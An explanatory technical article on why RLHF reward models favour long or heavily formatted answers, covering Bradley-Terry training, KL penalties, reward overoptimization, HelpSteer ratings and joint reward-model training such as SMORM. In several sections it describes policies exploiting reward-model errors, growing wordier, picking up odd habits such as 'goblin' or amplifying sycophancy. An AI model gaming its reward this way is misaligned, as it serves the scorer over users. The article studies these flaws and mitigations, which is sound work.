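# Reducing length and style bias in reward models trained on multiple preference objectives

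## How reward models are trained and how they come to favour long answers

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how good people would judge the answer to be. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because human judgement is slow and costly, and because most requests have no answer key that a computer could use to check the reply. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people, or often other language models, compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Then the assistant's language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

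Reward models often score an answer higher for being long, elaborate or heavily formatted, even when its content is no better. A policy trained on those scores becomes wordy.

### From preference pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Nobody gives either answer a grade. To get scores out of wins and losses, developers mostly borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that also serves to rank sports teams. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator picks $y_c$ over $y_r$ is then

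$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs.

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is about 0.69 and the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 1.17. Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, here 0.31. When the difference reaches 3, this factor falls to 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect on training.

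The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons therefore fix the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt alone. For example, adding 100 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtracting 7 from the score of every answer about tax would leave the fit to the labels unchanged, so comparing scores across prompts doesn't show which answer is better. Within a pair, whatever the answers share cancels out. The label records which answer won but not why, so any difference between them, including length, can influence the score.

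Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about annotators that yields the Bradley-Terry formula. Each answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the larger total. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, centred on zero whatever the answers are. If annotators as a group prefer longer answers, this last assumption fails. Their shared preference does not average out like noise, so the fitted score counts it as quality.

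Reward models also have little data on each answer. Sun and colleagues point out that the public arena that ranks chatbots had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little to estimate its score. A neural network has to predict the score from features of the text instead, and length is about the easiest feature to learn.

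### How developers use the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The reward model only needs to rank the answers correctly, so the size of the gaps between their scores doesn't matter.

The other main use changes the policy itself. A reinforcement learning algorithm, in most of the early work proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

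$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new policy's distribution over answers is from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty is used because the reward model was trained on earlier models' answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes how a drifting policy can reach answers on which the reward model is less reliable, and how optimisation then magnifies the reward model's errors.

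For an idealised policy that can represent any distribution over responses, the exact solution $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change this solution either. Rescaling the rewards does change it, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore still produce different policies.

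It is unclear how much protection the KL penalty gives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tracked policies with a second, "gold" reward model that stood in for true preferences. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. As the policy moved further from that model, the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from this pattern and adds that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on.

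### From a small skew to a wordy policy

The preference for longer answers in real labels can be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) measured it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of about 169,000 pairs. Chosen texts average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of 1.7 per cent, and in most pairs the difference is close to zero. These averages probably include the whole conversation, which both texts in a pair share, so they understate the contrast between the replies themselves. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) for preferred answers in the same collection and 75.7 for the others, a difference of about 5 per cent. The standard deviation is about 74 tokens in each group.

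Park and colleagues then trained a policy on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, under the same kind of KL constraint. The policy's answers were about twice as long, on average, as those in the data, and they were longer when the constraint was weaker.

Optimising against a reward model can turn a slight preference for long answers into a much stronger one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer wins 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, a set of human judgements on answers to open-ended questions. Suppose answers are either long or short, both kinds are equally good, and the starting model writes each half the time. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly scores long answers higher by ln(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. In the idealised policy, a reward gap of $\Delta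 r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, the same expression that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses to trace annotators' moods into a policy. With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes long answers 55.7 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the labels. This rises to 91 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.7 per cent with $\beta = 0.04$, the value that Singhal and colleagues used. Best-of-n sampling also amplifies the preference. If long answers outscore short ones by any margin, the best of four is long 94 per cent of the time.

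These figures show how a weak majority of annotators preferring longer answers can lead a policy to produce them almost always. They are not forecasts, because real policies stop short of the idealised optimum and real answers also differ in content.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a theorem about models that agree with a user's false beliefs, but it covers any bounded trait of an answer. For a given prompt, the trained policy shows more of the trait than the starting model exactly when the trait correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ across the starting model's answers. For best-of-n, the answer's reward quantile raised to the power n − 1 replaces the exponential. If the starting model's answers never vary in a trait, training cannot increase it, however much the reward model favours it. As $\beta$ shrinks, the few highest-scoring answers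 dominate, so a reward model whose average scores look neutral about length can still produce a wordy policy if its top scores go to long answers.

The early reports of length bias date from October 2023 and cover models that are small and old by today's standards. Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on three datasets: WebGPT, technical questions from Stack Exchange with upvotes as labels, and synthetic dialogues from RLCD. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bands and measured the gain that remained within the bands.

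| Preference data | Longer answer wins | Correlation of length and reward | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The dataset whose labels favoured long answers least produced the strongest correlation between reward and length and the largest growth in answer length, so the imbalance in the labels cannot be the whole explanation. Singhal and colleagues examined individual training pairs and found that the reward models had low confidence on most of them. The models' high-confidence predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when they were wrong. The team also replaced the learned reward with a formula based only on length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56 per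 cent of simulated comparisons, against 58 per cent for the policy trained on the real reward model. The team acknowledges that the simulated judges were language models and may also have favoured longer answers. Tripling the KL penalty cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120 but barely changed answer length on the other two datasets.

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) saw the same correlation in a reward model trained on Anthropic's preference pairs and proposed product-of-experts training as a remedy. The effect depended on the starting model, with PPO lengthening one model's answers by 34 per cent and those of two others by 7 and 2 per cent. On a summarisation task, removing the KL penalty made the summaries more than four times as long, and GPT-4 judged them worse.

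### When a preference for length is a bias

Labels from language models can add to the bias towards long answers. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that a single model had written to three creative-writing prompts, and showed it each pair in both orders. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 nearly always picked the longer answer. Saito and colleagues did not call this a bias, because the longer answers might have been better. They then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on Anthropic's preference pairs. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the human when the human had picked the longer answer, and agreed much less when the human had picked the shorter one. Their measure of this gap, which would be zero if length made no difference to agreement, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5, both of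 which are long out of date. The human annotators also favoured longer answers, so the figures show how much more the models favoured length than people did, but not how far either group's choices departed from quality.

Length bias is a difference in reward that length causes and that the quality of the answer does not justify. A correlation between length and reward is not enough to show this bias, because longer answers often include a needed step or caveat that shorter ones omit. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be legitimate to reward for that reason. Style bias is the same kind of unjustified difference, caused by any feature of how an answer is written rather than what it says. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among these features, alongside length.

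Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if, given the prompt and the answer's other listed features, the expected true reward does not vary with it. This definition is exact but hard to apply, because nobody observes the true reward and the result depends on the set of answers and the list of features. Length usually carries some information about the true reward, so it may well count as relevant. A yes-or-no classification would then miss the more likely fault, which is that a reward model gives length a weight with the right sign but far too large a size.

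A practical test has to vary length while holding quality constant. Counterfactual tests do this by changing an answer's style but not its content. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used grade-school mathematics, where a correct solution stays correct when padded. For each problem, they wrote a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a verbose correct one (477 words) and an incorrect one (184 words). By their standard, a reward model should pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose, but it need not ignore length altogether.

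All five reward models tested failed, though in different directions. An older one did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but favoured correct answers at a high rate when they were verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, were biased against long answers and could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A reader who wanted a quick sum would have good reason to score a 477-word solution below a concise correct one, but hardly below a wrong answer.

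### A personality reward and its goblins

The mechanism works for any style feature that a reward happens to favour, even a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the increase to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses and 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, or nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Investigators then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with either word higher.

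This comparison is between answers to the same task, but those answers may differ in other ways. An answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful overall, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the reward came from preference pairs. Still, it is hard to argue that using one odd word much more often makes answers better.

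OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to responses without that prompt, where mentions of creatures grew by nearly the same proportion during training. The company suspects a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning were added to the examples that later models learn to imitate. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to the model's prompt in the coding tool Codex.

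## Training on pairwise choices and attribute ratings together

Preference pairs record which response an annotator chose but not why. Ratings of separate qualities can supply part of the reason, and several groups have trained reward models on both. The hope is that scoring verbosity on its own scale will help the model learn to recognize wordy answers without mistaking wordiness for quality.

### Five ratings for every answer

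The most useful public ratings for this purpose are in NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It contains 10,681 prompts, almost all from conversations shared by ChatGPT users, with two answers to each. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Complexity refers to the language of an answer, which gets 0 if a child could follow it, 2 if it calls for roughly a high-school education, and 4 if it reads like the work of an expert in the field. Verbosity depends on what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings. A 0 means the answer is as concise as possible, a 2 that its length is about average for the request, and a 4 that it is particularly long or detailed. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains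 religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity, while an eight-word sentence with the same meaning gets 2 and loses a point on helpfulness.

The guidelines assign a verbosity rating of 4 whether the length comes from repetition or from rich and insightful detail, so a high rating is not necessarily a fault. The style ratings are also noisier than those for helpfulness and correctness. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, even after the team had filtered out outlying ratings. Agreement on coherence was also 0.43.

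To predict the ratings, Wang and colleagues took a language model and replaced its output layer with a linear layer that returns five numbers. Write $f(x,y)$ for the vector that the rest of the model, the backbone, computes from prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\mathbf{r}$ for the five human ratings. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\rVert^2 ,$$

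where each column of $W_M$ is one attribute head. Suppose annotators gave an answer 4, 4, 4, 1 and 2, and the model predicts 3.5, 4, 4, 1 and 3. The loss is 0.25 for helpfulness plus 1 for verbosity, or 1.25. Unlike the pairwise loss, this one fixes the level of the scores as well as the gaps between them, so a developer can compare scores across prompts.

### Whether a verbosity head keeps length out of the quality score

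Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on separate verbosity ratings can distinguish verbosity from overall quality, whereas one trained on pairwise choices alone may confuse the two. They did not train the same model without the verbosity ratings to test this.

The loss does not guarantee that adding a verbosity head will keep length out of the helpfulness score. For a fixed backbone, the loss is a sum of five separate errors, so the best helpfulness head is the same with or without a verbosity head. If annotators rate longer answers as more helpful, the helpfulness head will use length. A verbosity head can change this only through the backbone, which it pushes to represent length more clearly. That could make it easier for the helpfulness head to discount length, or easier to exploit it.

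The ratings themselves probably matter more than the verbosity head. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness has a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity and 0.18 with complexity, compared with around 0.25 for both in the team's earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues think the correlations fell because verbosity and complexity influenced the new annotators less. The new answers were also three times as long on average and came from stronger models, so extra length may have added less to their helpfulness. Either way, training on these helpfulness ratings should do little to make a model favour long answers, even without that head.

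A separate verbosity score lets a developer correct for verbosity afterwards by subtracting that score. The team did this when it tested its 70-billion-parameter model, giving verbosity a weight of −0.4.

### Ratings first, then choices

Four months later, the NVIDIA group released a second set of labels for the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators who had rated both answers to a prompt also had to pick one and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. After cleaning, 7,118 pairs remained.

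The guidelines for these choices told annotators to prioritise instruction-following, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. Annotators had to penalise needless verbosity and prefer the shorter of two answers that tied in every other respect. They also had to prefer the better-formatted answer when the prompt did not ask for a format. In the guidelines' example of a slight preference, about photosynthesis, the longer answer wins for its formatting and additional facts. A reward model that learns to favour formatting from these labels is therefore learning a preference that annotators were told to apply.

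To use the strength of each choice, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss by it:

$$-m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad m \in \{1,2,3\}.$$

Multiplying the loss by $m = 3$ for a "much better" pair has the same effect as showing the model that pair three times. An older method instead subtracts $m$ from the score gap inside the sigmoid, so the gap must be larger to reach the same loss. If the preferred response in a "much better" pair already scores 1 point higher, the older loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94.

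The team compared the methods on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly, averaged over four categories. The Chat-Hard category pairs very good answers with merely good ones. All the models below started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

| Training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
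|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry alone | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 | 84.9 |

Comparing the first two rows comes close to the missing test of the verbosity head. Predicting four more attributes raised the Chat-Hard score by 1.3 points but did not raise the overall score, even though the team had searched for the best attribute weights on RewardBench itself. With about 3,000 test pairs, chance alone moves an overall score near 93 by about half a point, so none of these gaps is strong evidence.

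Training on both kinds of data gave the best result, but only in one order. The pairwise choices seem to have added information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases. Replacing the choices with pairs derived from the ratings gave an average of 92.9 across the four category scores, no better than helpfulness regression alone.

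After the team extrapolated its weights, the combined model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest score at the time. The team then used it to train a policy with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. Average answer length grew from 1,729 characters to 2,200, despite the instruction to penalise needless verbosity. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was meaningful, because the policy's score on a length-corrected version of the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 38.1 to 57.6. That argument depends on the reliability of the benchmark's GPT-4 judge and its length correction.

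*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went back to pairwise choices without attribute ratings. Its 40,476 samples add science, programming and 13 languages other than English to general conversation. Annotators recorded which response they preferred, how strongly, and briefly why. The reward models used the scaled Bradley-Terry loss without a regression stage.

The team also stopped using RewardBench, because the best models were scoring above 95 per cent and some of the test's pairs contained cues that revealed the correct answer. In the mathematics section, for instance, correct and incorrect solutions marked their final answers with different formatting. The team switched to RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varies the style of both. On its hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted, the model that had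 scored 94.1 on RewardBench was right only 48.0 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. A model can therefore score highly on RewardBench and still have a severe style bias.

Training data had a large effect on this bias. Wang and colleagues trained one model on the English and programming data and another on the multilingual data, using the same base model and loss. When both answers were concise, the two models picked the correct one about equally often, 84.6 and 84.7 per cent of the time. When the wrong answer was verbose and the correct one concise, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent and the multilingual model's to 78.3 per cent. Neither model had a verbosity head. The policy trained with the English model still scored higher on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests with a GPT-4 judge, by 87.0 to 69.8. The English model may have been better in other respects,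 or the judge may also have favoured longer answers.

### Two heads on one backbone

HelpSteer2-Preference trained its model first on ratings and then on choices, and the final model returned only one score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues train on both at once in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (July 2025; ICLR 2026). They call their method SMORM, for joint single- and multi-objective reward model.

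SMORM has one backbone, which turns a prompt and answer into the vector $f(x,y)$. A preference head with weights $w_S$ turns this vector into a single overall score. Attribute heads with weights $W_M$ turn the same vector into predicted ratings. The loss adds the two objectives together:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f(x,y_r)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - \mathbf{r}\big\rVert^2 .$$

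The first term is computed over a dataset of preference pairs, $D_S$, and the second over a dataset of rated answers, $D_M$. The two datasets need not share any prompts or answers, which is the method's practical advantage because preference pairs are plentiful and careful ratings are scarce. At each training step, the pairs update the preference head, the ratings update the attribute heads, and both update the backbone. Each dataset can therefore affect the other's scores only through $f$.

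A developer can then compute the reward in three ways. SMORM-F uses the preference head alone, SMORM-L takes the plain mean of the attribute heads, and SMORM-M averages the scores from both. Each needs only one pass through the backbone, whereas two separate reward models need two.

With HelpSteer2's ratings, higher verbosity raises the plain mean. If two answers have the same predicted ratings except for verbosity, which is 1 for one answer and 4 for the other, SMORM-L scores the wordier answer 0.6 higher. SMORM-F doesn't add the verbosity rating to its score, but the loss doesn't prevent its preference head from using length.

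### What the two theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. Theorem 1 links the preference head's score $r_s$ to the mean of the attribute heads, $r_m$. It states that, for every prompt and answer,

$$r_m(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon .$$

A high overall score thus guarantees a minimum average attribute score. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as policies trained on both kinds of head.

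The theorem assumes that the backbone's vectors are bounded and vary in every direction, and that both kinds of head have reached the best possible fit. Its most important assumption is that the overall score correlates positively with the sum of the attributes. Formally, the attribute heads' total score for the chosen answer minus their total for the rejected one must average at least zero over the preference pairs. The proof splits the attribute heads into a part along the preference head's direction and a remainder. The condition makes the first part non-negative, which gives $c$, and the bound on the vectors limits the remainder, which gives $\varepsilon$.

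The condition is plausible because annotators mostly choose answers that are more helpful and correct, and in HelpSteer2 all the other attributes correlate positively with helpfulness. But the sum includes verbosity. If the chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones and otherwise no better, their higher verbosity scores would raise the total, and the condition would still hold. The theorem is therefore compatible with a preference head that rewards only length.

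The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the answer with the higher overall score has the higher average attribute score. If $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, and two answers have overall scores of 3 and 1, it guarantees only that their average attribute scores are at least −0.5 and −1.5, respectively, so the second answer could still have the higher average. Zhang and colleagues do not estimate $c$ or $\varepsilon$ for a trained model, and $\varepsilon$ becomes very large if the backbone's vectors barely vary in some direction. The proof also doesn't depend on joint training. It treats the backbone as fixed, so it would apply equally to two heads trained separately on a frozen backbone.

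Theorem 2 states that joint training lowers the expected squared error of both kinds of head. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. If both tasks depend on the same backbone parameters, adding the second task provides more information about them, so the parameter estimates and predicted rewards vary less from one training sample to another. The proof keeps the assumptions of Theorem 1 and adds some standard ones from statistics. It shows a strict gain in information in one direction of parameter space, but this does not justify its conclusion that the gain is strict in all directions.

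Expected squared error has three parts: variance, irreducible noise in the labels, and the square of the estimator's bias, where bias is the gap between the average prediction and the target. Zhang and colleagues assume the bias is approximately zero, reasoning that the model is large enough and trained for long enough. But the target is the score that generates the labels, so if annotators systematically prefer long answers, an estimator without statistical bias will reproduce that preference. Joint training would then reduce the random error, but the reward would still be skewed towards length.

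### Benchmark results

The main experiments used two small language models, gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, as backbones. The preference pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. Zhang and colleagues took the ratings from HelpSteer2 when they used 40,000 pairs, and from UltraFeedback, a set of 240,000 answers rated by GPT models, when they used 400,000. Each cell below gives the score of a head trained alone, then its score after joint training.

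| Backbone and pairs | Preference head, RewardBench | Attribute heads, RewardBench | Attribute heads, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2B, 40,000 | 64.2 → 71.0 | 55.8 → 65.4 | 51.8 → 54.1 |
| gemma-2B, 400,000 | 68.2 → 72.8 | 50.6 → 63.6 | 50.2 → 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B, 40,000 | 68.5 → 77.8 | 66.0 → 79.9 | 52.0 → 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B, 400,000 | 76.3 → 79.8 | 76.3 → 80.7 | 57.2 → 62.6 |

Every score rose. The preference head also beat GRM, the best competing method, in all four settings, though by much less, scoring 71.0 against 69.5 in the first row and 79.8 against 79.5 in the last. GRM keeps training the reward model's backbone to generate text, to preserve its language-modeling ability. The gains carried over to other sources of data. With gemma-2B and 40,000 pairs, accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, rose from 70.3 to 77.4.

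The improvement varied by category, which the averages don't show. More than half of the preference head's improvement in the first row came from Safety, where its score rose from 66.2 to 81.1. Its Chat-Hard score rose from 37.5 to 44.1, which is still worse than chance. With 40,000 pairs, the attribute heads of Mistral-7B gained 22.6 points on Chat and 29.3 on Safety, but only 1.7 on Chat-Hard. With 400,000 pairs, their Chat-Hard score fell from 65.1 to 61.0.

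It is also hard to attribute the gains to the verbosity ratings. UltraFeedback rates helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, so the models trained on it had no verbosity head, yet their preference heads still improved by 4.6 and 3.5 points. The gains with HelpSteer2 were larger, at 6.8 and 9.3 points, but those models were trained on a tenth as many pairs and so had more to gain from any additional data.

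More data may account for part of the improvement in every comparison, because the jointly trained model is trained on both the pairs and the ratings, while each model it is compared with is trained on only one of them. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to a fair comparison, Zhang and colleagues converted HelpSteer2's ratings into preference pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on both forms of the same labels. The attribute heads' scores rose from 51.3 to 56.8 on RewardBench and from 49.2 to 53.0 on RM-Bench. So the pairwise loss itself seems to help the attribute heads, although all these scores are close to chance.

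On RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter SMORM with learned attribute weights scored 89.0, against 88.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model from the original HelpSteer2 work, though SMORM had 40,000 additional preference pairs to learn from. Performance was not very sensitive to the balance between the two losses. Multiplying the ratings loss by values between 0.01 and 10 improved both the preference head and the attribute heads, while multiplying it by 10 made the preference head slightly worse than one trained alone, and 0.01 had the same effect on the attribute heads.

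### Policies scored by a gold model

A reward model that ranks a fixed set of answers correctly may still become unreliable when a policy optimises against it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using a gold reward model as a stand-in for true preferences, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on all of Unified-Feedback. The policy was gemma-2B.

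In the best-of-n test, the reward model chose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. In the reinforcement learning test, PPO trained the policy on 20,000 prompts with no KL penalty, which left the policy free to exploit the reward model's errors. In the harder version of both tests, the reward models were trained on a different collection of pairs, Skywork80K, and scored answers to prompts from Unified-Feedback.

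With gemma-2B as the backbone in this harder version, the gold scores for SMORM-F and SMORM-M rose throughout and finished well above those of the other methods. GRM's gold score rose under PPO but fell in best-of-n. The gold score for ODIN, which has separate heads for quality and length, rose modestly in best-of-n but fell under PPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting for length alone is not enough. With the larger Mistral-7B backbone, neither an ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear signs of exploitation, but SMORM still did better.

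The most informative comparison is between SMORM-M and the averaged scores of two separate reward models, one trained on the pairs and one on the ratings. The separate models used the same data sources as SMORM-M but did not share a backbone. Their averaged score led to a steady rise in gold score under PPO, but in best-of-n it did worse than an ordinary pairwise reward model, apparently because the model trained on ratings was weak. SMORM-M did better in both tests, so the shared backbone probably helps beyond the effect of the extra data.

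A rising gold score is weaker evidence about length, because the gold model was also trained on preference pairs and its scores will favour long answers if those pairs do. The policies could generate at most 512 tokens, which limited how much longer their answers could become, and Zhang and colleagues do not report answer lengths.

They do report how the attribute heads of a trained SMORM scored the policies' answers during PPO. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With SMORM-F, all five rose. If the scores are accurate, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model seems to have gained only style. But the SMORM-F policy became more verbose too, and the scores are not independent evidence of quality, because the attribute heads share a backbone with the preference head whose score the policy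 was trained to maximize.

### The 75.7 per cent win rate

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the trained policies on 500 prompts from Unified-Feedback. With 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 ratings, the SMORM-F policy beat the policy trained on an ordinary reward model 75.7 per cent of the time and lost 23.8 per cent. It beat the GRM policy 69.5 per cent of the time. Sampling error on 500 prompts is about four percentage points either way, which is too small to explain these margins.

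Length may have influenced GPT-4o's ratings. The instructions listed level of detail as one of three qualities to rate, along with harmlessness and helpfulness, and listed it again, with depth, among the factors to consider. They also ruled out marking down an answer cut off by a length limit. An answer that reached the 512-token cap could therefore earn credit for its detail without losing any for being unfinished. Saito and colleagues found that earlier GPT-4 models already favoured longer answers without such instructions.

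The judge's preference for longer answers could by itself produce a win rate close to the reported 75.7 per cent. Suppose the two policies are equally good, the judge picks the longer answer 80 per cent of the time, and SMORM's answer is longer for 90 per cent of prompts. SMORM would then win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent, of comparisons. If each policy wrote the longer answer half the time, the same judge would produce a 50 per cent win rate. If the ordinary policy usually wrote more, the judge's preference would count against SMORM, and the 75.7 per cent figure would understate SMORM's advantage.

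The evidence published with the result doesn't show which of these cases applies, because verbosity rose under both rewards. Knowing the average lengths of the two policies' answers would help considerably. A stronger test would repeat the comparison on pairs of similar length, with "level of detail" removed from the judge's instructions.

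## Combining attribute scores into one reward

A reward model with several attribute heads gives each answer a list of scores, and these lists often don't show which of two answers is better. For example, one answer might score 3.6 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, while another scores 3.4 and 1. Best-of-n sampling has to return one of them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single number per answer to raise or lower its probability. Developers therefore combine the scores in a weighted sum, where the weights set how much a point of verbosity counts relative to a point of helpfulness.

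### Fixed weights

The plain mean, which SMORM-L uses, gives verbosity the same positive weight as every other attribute and so rewards length directly.

Developers can also choose the weights. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used two sets of weights with their 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. For RewardBench, they searched for weights and got 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. These weights penalise wordiness but can still favour elaborate answers, because an answer that scores a point higher on both complexity and verbosity gains 0.15. To train policies, the team kept the first three weights and dropped complexity and verbosity. After PPO with this reward, the policy's answers to a set of two-turn questions averaged 1,497 characters, down from 1,514. However, PPO ran for at most 64 steps, and HelpSteer2's helpfulness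 ratings are barely higher for verbose answers.

Dropping verbosity from the sum ends the direct reward but can leave an indirect one. Write $h$ and $v$ for the helpfulness and verbosity scores, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$ for their standard deviations, and $\rho$ for their correlation. If the reward is $h + b\,v$, its covariance with verbosity is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h + b\,v,\; v) = \rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_v + b\,\sigma_v^2 .$$

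With $b = 0$ and a positive $\rho$, the covariance is still positive, so wordier answers score higher on average. The covariance is zero only at $b = -\rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_v$. That weight is about −0.27 for the human ratings in the original HelpSteer and about −0.10 for those in HelpSteer2, where the correlation is much weaker. A weight that suits one dataset can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

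### How ArmoRM sets the weights for each prompt

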